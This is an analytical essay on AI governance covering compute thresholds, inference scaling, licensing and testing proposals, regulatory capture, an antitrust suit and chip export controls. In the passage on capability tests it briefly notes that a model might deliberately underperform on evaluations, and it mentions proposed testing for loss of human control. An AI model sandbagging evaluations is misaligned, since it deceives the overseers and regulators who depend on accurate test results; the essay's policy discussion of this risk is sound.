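Training a model on a third more text probably changes the risk very little, since it should make the model's predictions only slightly better. At the pace of 2010 to 2023, training compute grows by that much in about ten weeks. Some ability could in principle appear suddenly between the two compute totals. OpenAI's engineers saw arithmetic scores jump at around 2 × 10²² operations while developing GPT-3, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. But nobody has shown that anything special happens at 10²⁵ operations.

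The formula also gives the same total for quite different models. A model with half the parameters, trained on twice as much text, has the same C, but it takes less compute to run and so is easier to spread. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes two models with equal training compute, only one of which has had safety training. The law treats them the same, though the one with safety training is much less dangerous.

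Any sharp threshold treats some nearly identical cases differently. A car at 56 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 54, and some people drive recklessly at 40, but police can enforce a speed limit far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the speed-limit example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to explain why lawmakers use proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they care about. That two nearly identical models can fall on either side of 10²⁵ is therefore a weak objection to the threshold. A much stronger objection would be that models far below the threshold can do what worries governments about the models above it.

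### Why the count drifts from ability

That gap can close for several reasons, and some are easier to legislate for than others.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. For language models, they have halved the computation needed about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, would take about 6 × 10²³ three years later. Removing duplicated and low-quality text from the training data can also shorten training. A regulator could lower the threshold in response, but it would need to know how much these improvements had reduced the computation required.

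More inference is harder to deal with. Developers can improve a trained model's answers by spending more computation on each question, for example by having it reason at length or make many attempts. Training compute doesn't change. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

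An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷. By the same rule, the 9 × 10²⁴ model in the example above would need only about one and a half times as much computation per answer to match the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model.

The rule is rough, as Ord reports that a tenfold increase in inference compute has been worth anywhere from about a threefold to a tenfold increase in training compute. Extra inference compute helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, but that point has been moving. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much inference compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

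A legislature might count inference compute toward the threshold, but the same model could then fall below it for one user and above it for another. Ord argues that this would regulate dangerous uses, although thresholds were meant to regulate dangerous objects. He considers a lower threshold for models trained specifically to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover more of the right models but give up much of the simplicity that makes a threshold attractive.

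Developers also use inference during training, generating many solutions with one model and training the next model on the best ones. The EU's broad definition helps capture this computation because it includes generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would miss much of it.

Distillation causes a related problem. A small model that learns from a large one's outputs benefits from computation that may have taken place in another company's data center. The practice is also at the center of a dispute between the United States and China. The EU's guidelines address part of the problem. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller version of a general-purpose model stays in that category if the larger original met the test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a rough test for modifications.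 A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 4 × 10²⁴. But a modification that uses well under a third can still change what a model does.

Hooker's most basic objection concerns what the law counts. People rarely use a model alone. They connect it to search engines and other software, feed it whole books, or combine several models so that each handles part of a task. These methods add little training compute but can add a lot of ability. Hooker found nothing in the 2024 rules about which models' operations to add together when several are combined.

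### Is a crude filter good enough?

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Neither the US government nor the EU explained why it chose its threshold. To justify a threshold, officials would need to know at what scale a dangerous ability appears, and Hooker argues that researchers are bad at predicting this. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Many published scaling laws are based on fewer than a hundred models.

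Her main evidence that scale matters less than it did comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Over about two years, the average of the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent, and many small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for instance, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. This is good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence about compute, which also depends on the amount of training data (the D in 6ND). Training a small model on a lot of text may take as many operations as training a large one on little.

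The executive order's lower threshold for biological models better illustrates what compute thresholds fail to measure. Hooker points to xTrimoPGLM, a biological model that was about six times over the threshold but did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. The threshold also applies only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it does not cover general models that can work with them too.

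Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with the model's abilities, and those abilities with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect. But they argue that Hooker judges thresholds by the wrong standard. In their view, a threshold should only be a first filter that picks out a few models for closer study, and tests of what each model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs. EU law already works this way for online platforms. Reaching 45 million monthly users obliges a platform to assess its risks, but doesn't prove that it is harmful.

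Tests of a model's abilities can't easily replace compute thresholds as a filter. A company can estimate compute before it trains a model, when precautions such as protection against theft are most useful, but it can only test a model that exists. Evaluators can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, since a slightly different prompt may reveal it. Companies could choose favorable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. A cloud provider can check a compute figure without seeing the customer's model, but checking a test result may require access to the model.

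The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. Those models go through some testing, and under the AI Act their developers can then ask for release from the category. The reply is much weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models the filter misses never reach the better test. The Commission can designate such models as a backstop, but officials must first identify them, which was the threshold's purpose.

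Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. That is a good reason to use compute to spot new dangers early, but a poor reason to rely on the same threshold two or three years later, when models trained with less compute have caught up.

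The argument hardly matters for many ordinary harms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* points out that a low-compute system in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a large model in a laboratory. Heim and Koessler agree. They think most AI law should not depend on compute, and would leave harms such as discrimination in hiring to rules about how organizations use AI.

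### How many models a fixed line catches

A threshold used as a filter must also select few enough models to examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have released 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶. The 90 percent ranges are wide: 103 to 306 for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher one.

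The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40 percent of this compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If that pattern holds, rapid growth in compute will push more models over a fixed threshold each year than the year before.

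In April 2025, the forecast's starting point, the research group Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Later counts don't clearly show whether the forecast is on track. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of more than 30 models above the EU's 10²⁵ line in May 2026, when steady growth from 30 to 165 would have produced about 50. But the same report says the number had more than doubled, which doesn't fit a starting count of 30, so the two counts probably used different criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that people expected tens of models to pass the EU line within months.

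Kumar and Manning warn that the forecast is not a count of regulated models. Some will be available only in China, for instance, and companies that modify existing models could add to the total. Even so, a line that caught a handful of models in 2024 could soon catch well over a hundred, and regulators will need the staff to examine them. (What this costs the companies, and which companies can bear it, is a matter for the next section.)

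Regulators have reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover more and smaller developers, many of whose models may be harmless. Regulators might also learn that models just above the threshold are safe, or that society has adapted to them, and either would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler call this a dilemma, and they find the AI Act's instructions for adjusting its threshold confused. The Act directs the Commission to adjust it for "increased hardware efficiency", but cheaper chips let more people perform 10²⁵ operations without making a model trained with that many operations more capable.

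The Commission has not yet changed the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. According to Bertuzzi, experts and national governments had urged a change by April, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text kept the same number.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. She would rank each year's models on several measures, only one of them compute, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU's threshold for risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60 percent of median income. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports part of the idea. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which is a manageable and stable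 number.

A relative threshold rises as the largest models grow, so a model with the same dangerous ability can be covered one year and exempt the next. Hooker's comparison with poverty tends to obscure this drawback. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to study the newest models, but it would be an odd way to control an ability that stays dangerous however common it becomes.

### What happened to earlier proxies

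The US government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from foreign weapons designers. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991, but commercial computers improved so fast that officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to 85,000. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses this history to show how a rule can fit its purpose well at first and later stop fitting it.

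Raising the limit kept the rule workable for a while, but in the late 1990s engineers learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Changing the limit could not fix this, because each machine in the cluster was legal to export. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

Compute thresholds have the same two problems as limits on computer speed. Better algorithms, like faster computers, make the threshold outdated, but a regulator who pays attention can adjust the number. Adjusting it doesn't solve the problem posed by inference, distillation and combinations of models. As with clusters of computers, the ability no longer comes from the single thing the law measures.

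The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set detailed rules for digital tape recorders, which Congress wrongly expected to become common. Its definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives, so when portable MP3 players arrived, a court held that the law didn't cover them. The law was obsolete within six years. Rules can also cover too much. A 2011 Nevada law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

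The Institute for Law & AI article still accepts that regulating advanced models almost certainly requires some compute threshold. It proposes modest remedies: stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and giving agencies the power to change it quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, goes slightly further and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric. Both sets of recommendations assume that officials can state the rule's purpose.

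### Defining the harm first

In *The LLM Mirage*, Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, dispute the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) Executive Order 14110 named real fears, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the threshold that triggered its duties measured computing operations, and no agency specified what level of help would count as turning AI into a weapon.

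Gupta and Reddie argue that compute rules also miss many of the AI systems that armies use. Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, trains software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such systems need good data for a narrow task, and training them takes far less than 10²⁵ operations. In a war, a cheap drone that reliably destroys an expensive vehicle may matter more than a much larger model.

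These examples are a stronger objection to chip controls than to reporting thresholds. The 2022 chip controls were meant to slow China's military modernization, so small military models are relevant to them. The general thresholds in the executive order and the AI Act are aimed at broad models whose abilities may surprise their developers, not at small military systems such as drones.

The second, political half of the argument is that when a control isn't tied to a definite harm, officials can change it without showing that the danger has changed. When the Commerce Department explained why it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, it said little about the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent. The later approval of H200 sales to China became a negotiation over commercial interests. Gupta and Reddie call this objective drift. A clear definition of the harm might not have prevented these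 decisions, since an administration can decide that trade matters more than a danger it fully understands.

One proposal defines weaponized AI by its effects. An AI system counts as weaponized if somebody intentionally uses it for harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. The definition also covers systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict or substantially reduce the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. A crop-monitoring model that would need major retraining to recognize military targets would not count. The approach follows the law of armed conflict, under which states review a new weapon by its effects and foreseeable use instead of by what it is made of.

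Gupta and Reddie want to apply the definition through "live" benchmarks, which evaluators would update and run continually. Each benchmark would specify its data, measure of success, conditions of use and hardware. A good test would measure whether a system can carry out a dangerous task. An existing benchmark on weapons of mass destruction mostly tests knowledge, and a model may answer many chemistry questions correctly without being able to carry out such a task. Cyber tests would record how often and how quickly a system breaks into deliberately vulnerable software in an isolated setting.

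The tests would cover computing power, data and algorithms, the three parts of the AI triad. Chipmakers seeking export licenses would lend evaluators new hardware, and companies with large private datasets would supply samples. Researchers would build the best systems they could from these, and evaluators would check whether dangerous abilities had advanced. The National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing, would host the work on a system cut off from the internet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency, would design the tests. The Commerce Department would then revise its thresholds to match the results.

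Gupta and Reddie's scheme would measure something much closer to the danger than compute, but it would be no easier to administer. A developer can work out 6ND on paper before training begins, while the scheme needs a secure laboratory, expert testers, and new tests whenever the technology changes. Heim and Koessler's doubts about testing all apply to it. Its definition also leaves a lot to judgment. An "asymmetric advantage" can come from software for logistics or intelligence analysis, and officials would have to decide case by case how much retraining separates a farm tool from a targeting system. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck, that developers could tailor models to the tests, and that a narrow idea of security could draw attention away from harms to civilians. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, and a way for outsiders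 to challenge what the tests measure.

A definition that ignores scale also makes it hard to decide whom to test, because it applies to every small image-recognition model that somebody could mount on a drone, and a great many people can build one. No agency could test them all, so it would still need something like a quick first filter. Gupta and Reddie keep compute thresholds but would use test results to set and revise them. Heim and Koessler use the threshold to choose which models to test, and a regulator could do that and also use the results to set and revise the threshold.

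Gupta and Reddie themselves raise the hardest case for either proposal. Suppose the benchmarks show that a cluster of mid-range chips is enough to automate the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Their scheme would require an immediate update to the Commerce Department's thresholds so that the controls cover the hardware an attacker would need. But mid-range chips are already in use worldwide, and a lower threshold would restrict only new exports.

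## How thresholds and licences affect competition among AI companies

A compute threshold determines which companies must pay to comply with regulation, as well as which models regulators examine. Critics fear that rules meant to restrain the largest AI developers will protect them from competition. This could happen in three ways. Compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. If a model needs approval before release, the delay does more harm to a newcomer with nothing else to sell. Regulators also rely on the leading developers for evidence and expertise, so those developers can influence what counts as a risk.

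### Fixed costs and the revenue floor

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a company's size. A developer needs lawyers, a written safety framework and people to run tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Covered by a rule for companies above $500 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
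| $5 billion | 0.1% | Yes |
| $500 million | 1% | As soon as revenue passes the line |
| $10 million | 50% | No |

A company with $10 million in revenue could hardly survive a $5 million compliance cost, but few companies that small would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would cost $100 million even at the low estimate, which *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also uses, so the company would need investors to pay for it. Compliance would add 5 percent to the cost of the run, which is unwelcome but not ruinous. The threshold protects small companies less as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $25 million in five years, and the $5 million compliance cost will add 20 percent.

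New York's RAISE Act protects small companies more directly. As first passed, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on compute in total. The amended act instead uses annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. California's SB 53 has the same revenue threshold as the amended act. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, while California does not, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

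Developers below the floor still have some duties if they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires them to publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework, review it every year, summarize their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state their assessments of risks from internal use.

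The floor removes most of the burden in the 50 percent case, but the burden jumps for companies that grow past it. For a company with $500 million in revenue and a 10 percent profit margin, a duty that costs $5 million takes a tenth of its profit. At $5 billion in revenue and the same margin, it takes a hundredth. The bill softens the jump slightly by using the previous calendar year's revenue, which gives a growing company some warning. It also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the heavy duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

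Large developers must also pay for the New York office that oversees them. The state will charge them "in pro rata shares", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, but the section doesn't specify what the shares will be based on. If ten developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the revenue floor and 0.02 percent for one ten times as large. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove this difference.

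A revenue test is also weak as a safety rule because a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing stays below the floor, however dangerous its model may be. Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that would close this gap by covering developers that have models above 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's 2025 proposal suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, as PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported, so the later version exempts more companies. Anthropic's head of state relations told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." WIRED disagreed, since building a competitive model now takes billions of dollars and a handful of startups might soon qualify.

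Companies that build products on someone else's model mostly avoid these duties but can still be affected by them. Their supplier may pass on its compliance costs, release its next model late or restrict what customers can do with it. A supplier that sells competing products has an extra reason to set unfavorable terms. Lawmakers can also place the duties directly on the customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate companies that use general-purpose models instead of the models' developers. That would have moved the cost from a few very large firms to many smaller ones.

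### What compliance has cost

Nobody appears to have measured what a frontier-AI law costs the companies it covers. RAISE has not taken effect, and SB 53 has applied for less than a year. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. For a model that costs $100 million to train, €400,000 is well under 1 percent, while 17 percent would be $17 million. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and tries asking chatbots to play compliance officers, which suggests how little data there is.

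The best measurements come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that applies to companies of nearly every size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of its effects. One found that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Another found that companies stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent because data is a small part of those costs. According to the review, the most reliable finding is that small companies bore the cost while large ones benefited as the market became more concentrated.

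Even a law with a modest average cost can harm competition, which supports the critics. But the GDPR applies many of the same duties to everyone, and the review recommends keeping the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as RAISE and SB 53 already do. The GDPR evidence therefore supports a revenue floor more strongly than it counts against compute thresholds.

### Waiting for permission

The American state laws SB 53 and RAISE require disclosure, but neither makes a developer wait for the government to approve a model. RAISE comes closest, since a large developer must file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay its share of oversight costs to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement works more like a business registration than a safety license.

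Waiting for pre-release approval could burden a newcomer far more than paperwork does. A startup that spends $20 million a month and has no product on the market would spend $60 million during a three-month wait, twelve times the yearly compliance cost in the earlier example. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. But delay also hurts the leader, because rivals have time to catch up, and a company that releases models often will spend more time waiting for approval.

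In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that his company had favored transparency laws while the risks were uncertain, because rules written too early might require useless work and miss the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for rules like those the Federal Aviation Administration applies to aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

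David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. He predicted long queues and an advantage for China, and accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that San Francisco has strict food rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. Aircraft are a closer comparison, because opening a restaurant doesn't cost $100 million, and two companies make most of the world's large airliners. The high cost of designing an airliner probably explains more of that concentration than certification does, and the same may be true of AI models.

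The aircraft analogy leaves out details that affect whether a queue forms. Anthropic's framework requires developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, but doesn't clearly require permission for each release. An agency could step in if a developer failed to publish its reports, used an unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or deployed a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several options for limiting this power, such as making the agency go to court and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike.

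OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, has nearly the opposite design. Developers of the most capable models would have to wait for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate them before release, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This rule would keep a startup from waiting indefinitely, but an established company would also benefit from it if CAISI had too few staff to finish on time.

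In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examines OpenAI's plan provision by provision. Khan notes that the deadline rule makes the tests weakest when the agency is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the agency misses a deadline. Khan also describes the audits and tests as a "tollbooth" for startups when they reach the frontier. Whether the plan keeps OpenAI's promise to protect startups depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for the tests, and the plan specifies neither. Public money for a new developer's first evaluation would answer much of this objection.

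### Who writes the tests

An agency can waive a fee more easily than it can acquire independent expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a regulator may adopt the industry's view without being bribed, simply because nearly everyone who understands the technology works in the industry. Gupta and Reddie similarly warn in *The LLM Mirage* that companies with the evidence gain power over the agenda.

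OpenAI's plan would have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development, although there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would develop the tests with the leading developers and use data those developers supplied. Khan argues that whoever defines the test defines what counts as dangerous, so industry-written tests could turn a neutral law into "an industry regime". If an agency can easily update its standards, companies can also keep trying to influence them.

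OpenAI's plan covers catastrophes but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan observes that most AI regulation deals with these omitted issues, and that they impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. Focusing on catastrophes is defensible because they may be irreversible, but it also suits the companies. Anthropic's testing rules are similarly narrow, although Amodei's essay proposes separate policies on jobs and surveillance.

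Some industry involvement is unavoidable. Amodei writes that when Anthropic set itself rigid safety requirements, minor items could take up 95 percent of the effort while serious risks went unlisted. If the people building the models misjudge what to test, an agency working without them would probably do worse. Khan would let companies contribute but have the government publish its methods, get independent checks and keep the final say over the text. She also questions OpenAI's preference for private auditors hired and paid by the companies they audit. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves.

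### What the companies asked for

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, though the largest companies should have welcomed it if regulation reliably protected incumbents. The 2024 bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety plans and a way to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still describes his feelings about it as mixed.

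SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, dropped most of what the companies had disliked and kept the disclosure duties. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That year, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz funded political committees to back candidates who favored lighter AI rules. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to build on SB 53 and RAISE and then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept such an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposals. Khan warns that Congress could abolish working state rules years before CAISI had the tests to replace them.

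Companies' positions on chip export controls closely follow their interests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI both want stronger controls. Amodei also wants more coordination with allies, and he credits the controls with much of America's lead. Both companies could gain a larger supply of chips and face weaker Chinese rivals, whereas Nvidia objected to losing foreign customers. License terms can divide companies further, for instance by exempting American cloud firms that build data centers abroad.

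### Does an incumbent's support show capture?

An incumbent's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because a company may support a rule that is good for the public, bad for its rivals, or both. Amodei made much the same point in a post on X, quoted by Kahn, where he wrote that whether regulation protects incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and the revenue floor in its framework is consistent with that. But Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $65 billion in August 2026, and $5 million is less than 0.01 percent of that. A company just above the floor would pay a far larger share of its revenue, so Anthropic could sincerely want strict rules and still gain from them.

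Opposition doesn't show that a rule is free of capture either, since companies may use their influence to weaken rules instead of writing burdensome ones. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. These are expert opinions, so they can't show how often companies succeed.

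The history of state laws fits that worry better than it fits the argument about barriers to entry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, finds that stricter versions failed and that the laws that passed largely follow existing industry practice. The findings in New York's amending bill, for example, describe published safety frameworks as something the major developers had "already voluntarily established". A law that requires what a company already does adds little to that company's costs, while a newcomer has to build the same system from nothing. So a weak law can still favor incumbents, although the revenue floor exempts most newcomers until they are large.

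The text of a rule is therefore better evidence of capture than a list of its supporters. A rule would look much more like capture if it had no exemption for small companies, let the leading developers write the tests, or gave existing models permanent permission while new ones waited. OpenAI's plan partly has the second feature, because companies would help write the tests. On the available evidence, this influence is a bigger danger than compliance costs.

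### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Companies could instead agree to be careful, but antitrust law limits such agreements. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said publicly that day that they agreed. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

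Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among rivals and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

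American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a central issue is whether the leading AI companies agreed to slow development. Executives who publicly endorse the same idea haven't necessarily made an agreement. Unlike a costly licence, an agreement to slow down would give smaller developers time to catch up, so the immediate losers would be customers waiting for better models. Newcomers would lose too if the leaders then pressed everyone else to accept the same limits.

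The companies differed on how much legal protection they needed. Amodei's September essay suggested that the government mediate talks between laboratories or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's June plan had asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. But in September, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. A waiver limited to sharing safety information might not cover the conduct the plaintiffs challenge, an agreement about how fast to develop AI. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Without a federal law, the companies would have to either slow down separately or test in court how far they may coordinate.

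## What chip export controls have and have not denied China

An agreement among the four American companies named in the lawsuit over a slowdown would not bind anyone in China. Anthropic and many supporters of chip controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). Export controls are Washington's main tool for slowing China. Four years after the first broad controls, Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, but their best models trail by only months. Critics of the controls usually stress how small the gap between models is, while defenders stress the large gap in computing power.

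### How a chip becomes controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a license mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is speed times bit length. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the October 2022 controls, requires a license to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

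A TPP limit alone would leave a gap, because a company could spread the same circuitry over several smaller chips, each of them legal. The 2023 rule therefore has a second test:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs a license if its performance density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimeters has a density of 8, so the rule covers it even though its TPP is far below 4,800.

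Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. It did far fewer calculations per second than the H100 but had faster memory, which often determines how quickly a chip generates text with a trained model. So the limits kept a good training chip out of China but let in a good inference chip. In April 2025, the government required a license for the H20 as well. TPP has the same weakness as a training-compute threshold, since it counts arithmetic and leaves out other things that make a machine useful, such as memory speed.

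Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, which includes practically every advanced chip. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS applied the rule to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all. BIS put them on the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. Any contract manufacturer making chips for them, in any country, then needed a US license before delivering them.

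Manufacturers must also presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless there is adequate evidence to the contrary. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS tightened this presumption in November 2026 by giving chip designers with ties to restricted countries fewer ways to overcome it.

A license requirement is not always a ban. For some chips and destinations BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse, and for others it considers each case. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and weaker chips from the first treatment to the second for Chinese buyers. Besides the supply conditions that protect American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips' performance before they leave. (The government also wanted a share of the revenue.)

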